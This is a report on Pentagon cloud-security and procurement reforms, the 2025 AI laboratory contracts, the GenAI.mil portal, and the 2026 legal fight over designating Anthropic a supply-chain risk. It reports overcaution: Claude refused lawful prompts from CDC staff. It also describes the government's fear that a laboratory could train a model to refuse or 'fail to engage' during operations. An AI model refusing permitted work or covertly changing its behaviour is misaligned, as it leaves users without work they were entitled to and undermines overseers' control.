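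| Minimum background investigation | Tier 2 at levels 4 and 5, Tier 3 at level 6 | No reported change | Tier 3 at all three levels |

Release 7 also treats everyone at the provider who has access to the information systems as an administrator. InfusionPoints advises companies to count developers, analysts, outside vendors and on-call staff as well as those with administrator passwords. In its reading, anyone who provides technical support needs vetting, even if a colleague enters the commands. On that reading, Release 7 appears to close the route that the September text left open to engineers from friendly countries.

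The step from Tier 2 to Tier 3 is larger than it sounds, because the government uses Tier 3 investigations for Secret clearances. Companies cannot carry out these investigations themselves. InfusionPoints argues that DISA should phase the rule in because the government causes most of the delays. It suggests that providers meanwhile record each unvetted person as a known weakness and agree interim access with the authorising official. The firm sells help with this work, but its point about who controls the timetable is fair.

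Suppose a researcher at Larkfield, the fictional laboratory, is a British citizen without a green card. The researcher works out why the military's chat assistant keeps failing and dictates the fix to an American colleague. The September rules would probably have allowed this if the colleague understood the code and logged the session. Under InfusionPoints' reading of Release 7, the researcher would have to qualify first or explain the bug on a system that holds no defence data.

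Release 7 drops the grace periods that expired at the end of 2025, so level 5 and 6 providers can no longer use them to delay moving to the current federal control catalogue. DISA reissued the guide for military customers on 13 August 2025, with less visible changes. Its rules cover what the customer sets up, such as deleting unused virtual machines and sending logs to a central store, so a customer could have followed all of them without learning who maintained Microsoft's cloud.

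### FedRAMP without its joint board

Other officials were trying to speed up approvals. A January 2025 report by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, found that the manual reviews and extensive documents required for an authority to operate were delaying critical software, according to PilieroMazza's *SWIFT to Launch May 1*. The civilian programme that the Pentagon's levels are based on had a similar problem.

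FedRAMP's Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Pentagon, Homeland Security and GSA, used to review selected services itself. In a 2024 memo, M-24-15, the White House replaced it with a FedRAMP Board that oversees the programme instead of approving individual products. The White House also told FedRAMP to offer more routes to approval and to automate its work. DISA still preferred the old board's approvals in its January 2025 guide, though the board had stopped issuing them.

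The result was FedRAMP 20x, which began as a pilot in 2025. On the traditional route, a provider finds an agency to sponsor it and explains in writing how it meets each control. For the pilot, FedRAMP required no sponsor and accepted machine-readable results in place of most of the writing. The provider works from "key security indicators", short statements of what a secure service should do. To show that administrators log in securely, it might run a script that checks every administrator account's settings and reports any that fail. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025) argues that for simple services built for the cloud, most of the assessment can run continuously using such checks.

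The first stage of the pilot was open to anyone and drew more companies than the staff could handle. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete submissions between 30 May and 18 August 2025, and reviewers finished 13 of them. By the end of September, FedRAMP had authorised 12 at the Low level, for a year each. It granted the first four authorisations less than four months after the launch (FedRAMP, 2025), including one for InfusionPoints.

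The second stage, which tested the Moderate level, started late, on 18 November, because of a government shutdown. FedRAMP limited it to companies that had passed the first stage, AI services it had prioritized, and a few other kinds of product in short supply. FedRAMP received 14 submissions, issued the first approvals on 6 March 2026 and had granted eight by the end of that month. It then declared the pilots over and planned to take public applications between July and September 2026. Knox Systems describes the public application route as open.

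The older route also sped up. FedRAMP completed a record 144 authorisations in fiscal 2025 and cleared its backlog. In December its director told the board that staff were processing traditional packages in less than the 30-day target (FedRAMP, 2025). That time covers only FedRAMP's own review, which comes after a company has spent months preparing and an assessor has tested the service. Still, most of the gain so far came from processing traditional packages faster, and 20x contributed about twenty pilot approvals.

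The public FedRAMP 20x programme opened with only Low and Moderate certifications. That rules out military impact levels 5 and 6, so 20x does not yet help a laboratory get its model onto SIPRNet. A 20x Moderate certification could plausibly support level 2, and perhaps a level 4 application if DISA's assessors accept automated results as the starting point for their extra requirements.

### The Pentagon's software fast track

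The Pentagon had already simplified how it buys software, so security approval had become the slow step. On 24 April 2025 Katie Arrington, who was performing the duties of chief information officer, signed a memo creating the Software Fast Track (SWFT). The Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* describes SWFT as a reform of how the department acquires, tests and authorises software.

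Arrington had spoken of "blowing up" the existing process. In the version Arrington described that spring, a supplier would submit a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a program, including code borrowed from public projects. A flaw in one widely used component can affect thousands of products, and buyers need the list to know which of them to fix. An independent assessor would certify the supplier's evidence, AI tools would screen it, and a product that passed would receive a provisional approval without waiting for staff to read a long file.

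SWFT formally began on 1 June 2025 with a 90-day plan, and the department's requests for ideas drew more than 400 responses, according to AFCEA's *SWFT Initiative Makes Progress, Collects Information From Industry*. Collins (2025) reported in *SWFT Industry Feedback Highlight Challenges, Opportunities in Pentagon’s Software Security Initiative* that Arrington published a summary of them in December. By then, the plan was to turn the sprint into a permanent automated system for the whole department, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many products SWFT has approved or how long an approval takes, so outsiders cannot yet compare it with the old process.

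### The new risk construct

SWFT deals with products as they arrive, while the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which the Department of War (2025) announced on 24 September, covers a system from first design to daily use. It replaces the department's Risk Management Framework, the process that leads to an authority to operate. The department complained that the old framework relied too much on "static checklists and manual processes" (Pomerleau, *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework*).

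MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* lists the construct's five phases and ten principles, which include automation and continuous monitoring. Engineers choose protections during design, put them in place during the build, and test them under stress before the system goes into full service. Automated monitoring starts when the system joins the network, and in operation its defenders watch live displays and can respond immediately when the risk changes. An official still accepts the risk, but should be able to rely on current readings instead of the thick file the old process produced, which began to go out of date the day after signing.

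Price (2025) argues in *Understanding the DoD's New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* that much of this was already in the NIST guidance behind the old framework, which asks organisations to manage risk at the level of the whole organisation, the mission and the individual system. On that view, the Pentagon had good guidance but applied it as a form-filling exercise, and a new name alone will not change that.

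The department has released no figures showing that the construct has shortened approvals. Not everyone has adopted the new vocabulary. In August 2026, Knox Systems was still telling software companies that military customers would authorise their services under the NIST process, with monthly scans and lists of remaining weaknesses.

### Do automated checks lose rigour?

The objection to faster approvals is that a script can confirm, for example, that a service encrypts its stored files, but not that the design is sensible or that staff follow the written procedure. The provider also writes the checks, so a badly written one can pass a weak system. The first 20x pilot gives this worry some support. It had few rules about form, and companies took widely varying approaches, according to Knox Systems' summary of FedRAMP's findings.

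Supporters of automation can point to Microsoft, which went through the full paper process, with written plans, outside assessors and government reviewers. Senior officials still failed to notice its use of engineers in China for nearly a decade, under three presidents. A written plan's usefulness depends on how candid its author is and how closely reviewers question it, and Microsoft's 2025 plan did not disclose the engineers in China.

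That is a good argument against relying on paperwork, but it doesn't show that scripts would have caught the escorts. An automated check would have found a cleared American logging in with a valid token and entering permitted commands. A reviewer needed to ask who was telling the escort what to type. The September 2025 logging rule would help more, because software can search a daily record of names and countries for a forbidden country, but the provider still has to enter the escorted engineer's details truthfully. Similarly, SWFT's bill of materials can show an old component in a program but not who maintains the service once it is running.

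Automated checks suit system settings, because these can change hourly and an annual assessment catches the changes only by luck. Checking staff and subcontractors still requires an assessor to interview people and compare their answers with payroll and support records. The new programmes could give assessors more time for this work by sparing them from rereading descriptions of password rules. But if officials use the savings only to approve more products with fewer people, the next arrangement like Microsoft's could last just as long.

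The staffing rules may also offset some of the time that automation saves. A company could prepare its security evidence within weeks and still be unable to run a chat assistant at level 5 because its engineers are waiting for Tier 3 investigations and the authorising official will not accept an interim arrangement.

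## Four laboratory contracts and the GenAI.mil portal, July 2025 to January 2026

While security officials were rewriting the approval rules, the Pentagon's AI buyers began making agreements directly with the laboratories, which until then had mostly reached military users through Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. On 14 July 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) said the companies would help it develop "agentic AI workflows". In these, a model takes several steps by itself, such as searching a parts catalogue, comparing prices and drafting an order for a clerk to approve.

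### What "up to $200 million" meant

The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists awards of $200,000,000 each to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. AIQ Phase is evidently xAI, which announced an award of the same size that day, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). The $200 million was the most the Pentagon could pay under each agreement, and it legally committed only $1,999,998 of that, about one percent, at signing. OpenAI had received an award with the same ceiling and initial commitment on 16 June. The Pentagon had therefore initially committed a little under $8 million to the four laboratories, out of a possible $800 million.

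By the end of March 2026, the end date of OpenAI's award had moved from June 2026 to June 2027 and its recorded value had risen by one dollar, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial website's copy of the award record. These figures don't cover all the military's use of the models. CDAO said in its July announcement that it was also supplying them through an Army workspace and through department data platforms such as Advana and Maven Smart System.

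The official notices describe prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the department's business operations. OpenAI (2025) described its work almost entirely in business terms and wrote of improving health care for service members, making sense of purchasing data and supporting cyber defence. Anthropic planned to train prototypes further on defence data and to work with the military's experts on how adversaries might misuse AI.

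The contract notices list price, purpose, place of work and completion date, but no limits on use. OpenAI wrote that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies, and Anthropic listed "strict usage policies" among its commitments. Neither company said whether the Pentagon was subject to the same policies as other customers.

In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. As of January 2026, the Pentagon's version permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

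### Why the Pentagon used prototype agreements

All four awards were "other transaction agreements", which do not have to follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The two sides can negotiate them from a "blank sheet of paper", according to the Government Accountability Office's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). Congress first allowed such agreements in 1989, for research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and later extended them to the whole Defense Department and to prototypes and production. The department's commitments under prototype and production agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024.

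The legal definition of a prototype includes a novel application of commercial technology for defence purposes, so a model already on public sale can qualify once a laboratory starts adapting it to military work. The agreement must also meet one of four conditions. The easiest for a laboratory to meet is being a "nontraditional defense contractor", broadly a company that does not usually sell to the government. The award records for OpenAI and Anthropic both list nontraditional participation.

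| Matter | Ordinary contract | Prototype agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The Federal Acquisition Regulation and the Pentagon's supplement to it | Neither applies, so the two sides write their own terms |
| Buying on a larger scale | Normally requires competition | Needs no second competition if the company won the prototype competitively and completed it |
| Cost oversight | Can give officials more insight into the supplier's costs | Gives officials less insight, and OpenAI and Anthropic are exempt from federal cost accounting standards |
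| Disputes | The supplier must usually keep working until the dispute ends | Depends on what the two sides agreed |
| Usage restrictions | The two sides negotiate around standard clauses | The two sides start with no standard clauses |

The main attraction of these agreements is speed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that, according to Department of Veterans Affairs officials, an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time a laboratory may have replaced its best model several times. In March 2025 Hegseth made these agreements the default for software purchases, and in April President Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer them more widely.

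GAO warned that the flexibility of prototype agreements can also reduce accountability and transparency. Its 2025 review covered 18 weapon systems that had used these agreements. Ten planned to switch to ordinary contracts for production, partly so that officials could see costs and avoid overpaying. Competition is also harder for outsiders to judge. HigherGov's record of the Anthropic award, *HQ08832590014*, lists it as competed but doesn't give the number of bidders.

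The agreements have legal limits too. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) points out that existing laws require research or a prototype, which fits poorly when an office wants to buy a finished commercial product. MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, suggested that Congress could widen those laws. GAO, which hears protests over awards, found in an older case that the Army had broken the rules by giving a cloud company a follow-on production deal without competition. The Army had not given proper notice that a follow-on deal was possible and had not waited for the prototype to succeed, according to PubKGroup, a publisher of government-contracts news. To turn the laboratory awards into large purchases without competition, CDAO will have to meet both conditions.

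A contract's disputes terms could matter more than its price to a company that may later object to how the military uses its model. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google software to identify cars, buildings and people in drone footage. Management refused, but later chose not to seek a follow-on contract.

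Trope, a lawyer, argues in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) that Google probably had no right to cancel. Under the standard disputes clause, a supplier must "proceed diligently" with the work during a dispute. Stopping would also have damaged the performance record that officials consult before making later awards. In a prototype agreement, a laboratory can ask for a right to stop work, and the Pentagon for a duty to continue. The July notices do not show what either side obtained.

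The Pentagon had its own reasons to negotiate carefully. Some of its older weapons programmes had run into trouble because the military lacked the technical data to maintain or change equipment without the original maker. In August 2025 the Pentagon issued a guide to help contracting officers secure the intellectual property rights needed to modify and upgrade AI systems. Trope argues that this strategy was coherent, but that the department undermined it within five months by threatening Anthropic instead of bargaining with it.

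### GenAI.mil opens with Gemini

On 9 December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a website that gave its staff a chat assistant for everyday work. Its first model was Google's Gemini, in a version called Gemini for Government. Google Cloud (2025) put the eligible workforce at three million civilian and military personnel, though the number who would become regular users was unknown at launch.

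GenAI.mil runs at impact level 5, so staff can use it for controlled unclassified information (CUI) but not for anything classified. Hegseth introduced it in a memo and an email to the workforce. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that the memo gave writing documents and conducting research as typical tasks. The department offered free training. DefenseScoop (2025) quoted Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that no other technology had brought a transformation like it in ten years.

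The official launch announcement also included a promise that Gemini would be reliable. According to CDAO, the assistant checks its answers against Google Search, which "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", meaning invented facts. Searching probably helps with questions that public web pages can answer, but it helps much less when a logistics officer asks about a unit's own stock. The level 5 authorisation is not evidence for or against the assistant's accuracy. The assistant can also base answers on passages it retrieves from documents (retrieval-augmented generation), but the accuracy of those answers depends on the passages it finds.

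Claude was missing from the portal, though not for security reasons. GSA and the Pentagon had authorised it for work at levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, and Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. When Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil in the autumn, officials told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

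Grant wrote in *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military* that a deal announced on 24 December would add xAI's Grok to the portal in early 2026. Lopez wrote in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department later added both Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the department's demands on the laboratories general policy. The department issued three memos on AI, data and innovation that day, and Hegseth gave a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) set out seven "pace-setting projects" to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force. One is GenAI.mil, which Hegseth wants to offer "at all classification levels". Another, Agent Network, would develop AI agents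 for decisions ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

Hegseth ordered CDAO to arrange with AI companies for the military to get their latest models within 30 days of public release. The order makes a company's ability to do this a "primary procurement criterion". By comparison, GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year when Microsoft put it in its Top Secret cloud.

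The 30-day target is also hard to reconcile with the cloud rules. DISA requires providers to give 30 days' notice of any significant change to an authorised service. If a new model counts as a significant change, the provider would have to give notice no later than the day it released the model to the public to meet the target. The July 2025 security guide makes the target more realistic, because offices can usually add a model to an approved system without a new authorisation.

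Hegseth told officials to remove "blockers", including authorisations to operate, testing and contracting rules, and to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by statute. It cannot waive Congress's ban on engineers from China and three other countries, but it may be able to waive DISA's own requirements. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the effort to make models behave as their makers and users intend.

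The passage that mattered most to the laboratories was headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'". In it, Hegseth objected to ideological "tuning" that keeps a model from giving truthful answers, and gave CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. He also required models to be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

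Accepting the clause would not change how a model behaves. A model trained to decline questions about choosing targets would keep declining them until its laboratory supplied a different version.

The order's wording also leaves some doubt about which deals it covers. GAO does not treat prototype agreements as procurement contracts, so a lawyer could argue that the July awards fall outside an order about contracts "through which AI services are procured". Officials did not treat the awards as exempt, and had been pressing Anthropic for the same language since the autumn.

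### What the laboratories' public policies prohibited

Of the four companies, OpenAI and Anthropic had the public rules that conflicted most plainly with Hegseth's demand.

| Matter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in force at the end of 2025 | Effective 29 October 2025 | Effective 15 September 2025 |
| Weapons | No development, procurement or use, including conventional weapons | No design or use |
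| Surveillance | No monitoring or profiling that compromises people's privacy | No domestic surveillance |
| Intelligence work | Only with OpenAI's review and approval | Foreign intelligence analysis for selected government bodies |
| Other exceptions for governments | OpenAI can approve national-security uses | Anthropic can tailor its terms to an agency's mission and legal powers |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) list weapons under threats to people's safety, alongside terrorism and harassment. A copy from earlier in October 2025 requires OpenAI's approval for national-security work. OpenAI lists the two rules as separate prohibitions, so it is unclear how they interact. An approved military project might still have to avoid weapons, or OpenAI's approval might cover them.

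Anthropic announced the new version of its usage policy in *Usage policy update* (2025). The exceptions in the table come from its page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, dated 16 March 2026. There the company says that its bans on weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations apply even to governments with tailored terms, and that the exceptions cover only models at the second of its safety levels, which rise with a model's capabilities. The Pentagon's actual terms allowed offensive cyber operations, so the public policy was a poor guide to what the military could do with Claude.

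Google and xAI were more accommodating. After the Maven protest, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was not developing AI for use in weapons. Google dropped that commitment from its published AI principles in February 2025, five months before its award. In February 2026, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful uses. According to the court, Hegseth said during a negotiation that many other vendors had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns, though this was his own description of their positions.

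### Who should set the limits

The department's argument starts from accountability, since voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove the head of an AI company. In January 2026 Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". A practical objection is that an officer with access to four companies' models would have to check four lists of prohibited uses, and somebody would have to decide what a term such as "mass surveillance" covers in a real operation. If the company decides, it gains some influence over that operation.

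Officials could point to a civilian example from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. But a planner in the middle of an operation might not have time to wait for a fix.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's proposed limits in emails to Michael that began on 4 December 2025. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the limits came from knowing how the company's models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the department about its operations. Laboratories do have an advantage in judging a model's reliability, because they have trained it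 and watched it go wrong in many settings, whereas Congress had only just ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing models.

This argument supports a warning more clearly than a prohibition. A truck maker states a maximum load, and an army that exceeds it in an emergency does so at its own risk. The Pentagon could likewise read Anthropic's test results, run its own tests and decide for itself. A laboratory can reply that the people harmed by an unreliable weapon are not the ones who accepted the risk, and that a seller may decline to take part. A limit based on reliability should also end once the model is reliable enough, so the two sides could in principle agree on a test the model must pass for the limit to be lifted.

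The case against mass surveillance is different, because a more reliable model would make surveillance more effective. Amodei mainly argued that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible. An analyst can read a few hundred public posts in a day, while a model can read millions and link them to named people, and laws written with human analysts in mind may permit both. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability concern. The claim about outdated law is a political judgement, and the department can fairly answer that Congress should fix the law. Anthropic's answer is that Congress may take years, and that the company need not sell the tool in the meantime.

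"Lawful" is also a looser limit than it appears. Defense One (2026) read the January clause as holding AI to the legal standard that applies to force in general, with no higher standard for machines. Much of what restrains the military's use of AI is department policy, which a secretary can change without Congress, and Hegseth told CDAO in the same memo to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. A laboratory that accepts "any lawful use" because current policy requires human judgement over the use of force is relying on a policy the department can change.

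Usage restrictions are weak protection. The Pentagon's version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot intervene. The court called the usage policy a "purely contractual limit". OpenAI later criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies. In a 2026 statement about its own Pentagon agreement, OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in the contract but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Whether that arrangement restricts the military more than Anthropic's terms did depends on what happens when a lawful use crosses one of OpenAI's lines.

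The restrictions were weak, which counts against both sides' more dramatic claims. Anthropic could not have switched Claude off mid-mission, so its "veto" amounted to a right to complain and perhaps to end the agreement. For the same reason, its terms would not have stopped an official determined to ignore them. They could still have influenced officials who respect contracts, and lawyers would have had to consider them before approving a new use.

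Neither side disputed that Anthropic could decline to sell or that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if it wished. But the military was already using Claude in classified work, and at the end of January Amodei and Michael were still exchanging draft contract language. The talks broke down in late February.

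## The exclusion of Anthropic and the court cases, February to December 2026

In late February 2026 Anthropic still refused to drop its last two limits, the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. The August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California includes Heck's account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

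Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government. It might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later took the inconsistency of threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential as a sign that the designation was not sincere.

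Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The announcements of 27 February

President Trump posted on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

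A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He called the decision final and said that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have made Amazon, which was hosting Claude for the Pentagon, choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. It would also have stopped a shipyard with one Navy contract from buying Claude for its advertising staff.

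Civilian agencies began to comply within hours. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The State Department told staff in an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The nuclear-weapons agency ordered Anthropic to stop work. The first of these agencies acted before anyone in the government had written a finding about supply-chain risk.

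### Two designations on one day

The department began the paperwork on Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei since December, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. The department's acquisition chief and chief information officer relied on the memo when they recommended a designation under section 3252, the Pentagon's own exclusion law. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day.

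Hegseth also used FASCSA that day, through the process that lets one agency act without the interagency council. He found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk" and that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The urgency finding let him act before hearing Anthropic's objections. On 5 March the chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, by 1 September, and to write the ban into current and future contracts.

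In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and described the model as a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said Anthropic had raised the risk by insisting on limits beyond the law, claiming an approval role in operational decisions, taking the dispute to the press, and questioning the use of Claude during active operations.

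Negotiations were still under way on the morning of 4 March, two days after the date on the memo, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The first rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges to FASCSA decisions go straight to the D.C. Circuit appeals court, while those under section 3252 start in a district court. The courts' first rulings had opposite results.

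On 26 March Lin suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation until the case was decided. Lin (2026) restored the position of 27 February but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

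On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The three judges said Anthropic's refusal had prompted Hegseth's decision (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an armed conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The FASCSA designation therefore remained in force from April, while the other designation was suspended.

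The same judges heard argument on 19 May. Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson was openly critical of Hegseth's decision.

In early June Anthropic told the court that it had received the government's decision on its request for reconsideration. Later that month the court combined a second petition, No. 26-1162, with the original, No. 26-1049.

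### How each court read "risk"

Lin gave judgment on 27 August without a trial, because the parties did not dispute the main facts. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one on 25 September. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented.

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin concluded that Congress was targeting "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions for the law's predecessor described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An official therefore needed a concrete reason to suspect that Anthropic would secretly damage its product, and Lin found none. The government had called Anthropic untrustworthy, but Lin reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward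 questions or refusing terms. Otherwise the secretary could use the law against any company he found difficult.

FASCSA is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas noted that Anthropic has disabled some of Claude's abilities, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and trains the model on a "constitution", a written set of principles that includes balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. He considered this training a deliberate manipulation of how the product works, and he considered a refusal to be a denial of its use. He saw such manipulation as a "certainty" with Claude rather than just a risk, according to quotations in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*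 (2026).

Anthropic argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so implies bad intent. Lawyers often read a general word at the end of a list this way. Katsas rejected the argument because "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and does not always imply bad intent. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but considered its motive irrelevant.

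The wording gives Katsas some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, and another item, extracting data, need not involve malice. But the majority's reading is broad. Larkfield, the invented laboratory, might train its model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes. That training also shapes the product and denies the user a function, so it would seem to count as manipulation too. The secretary would still have to find that excluding Larkfield was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available. Those two requirements would then be the main protection for a supplier whose design choices the secretary dislikes.

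The rulings do not contradict each other on the meaning of the two laws. Katsas said so in the opinion, and the government had made the same point three weeks earlier in a filing that called the designations "distinct agency actions", as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported. Bad intent matters under section 3252 because an adversary is by definition hostile, but the majority reads FASCSA as not requiring the government to show bad intent. The judges disagreed more directly about the facts.

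### What counted as evidence

Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The government relied repeatedly on the 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave them little weight because they involved the commercial model and Anthropic had fixed the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the D.C. Circuit relied on refusals that Anthropic had already resolved. Each judge was answering a different question. A resolved refusal is little evidence of whether a company would commit sabotage, but it confirms that a model can decline a lawful task without warning.

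**Control after delivery.** On 17 March Michael told Lin's court under oath that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. Lin saw this as one of the government's several shifting justifications. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other opaque AI models.

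After that concession, the dispute was mainly about what Anthropic might put in the next model. Lin accepted Anthropic's evidence that cloud providers and the department test each new version, partly with prompts that imitate real missions, and that the department decides when to install it. The department could keep the old version if it was slow to approve the new one or distrusted it. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could train its contractual limits into the model, so the department had grounds to fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

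That reasoning can be reconciled with Lin's finding that the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual, because the two can be true at different times. Anthropic could not make a copy already on SIPRNet refuse to help with surveillance, but it could train the next version to refuse, and testing might not catch every such change. This technical concern is real, but it applies to every laboratory whose models the military uses, so the government had to rely on Anthropic's attitude to single it out.

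**Objections to an operation.** The majority described a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which left the department unsure whether the model would perform. Press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The California court gave a much milder account, in which Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude while talking to a software supplier to the department. Lin could not tell whether the executive doubted Claude's ability or the operation's legality or morality. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

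Michael's claim that Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions came from a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic could describe this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander in a hurry would see it as having to ask permission. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say over operations beyond the usage limits.

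### Punishment for speech

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for speech on matters of public concern. Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

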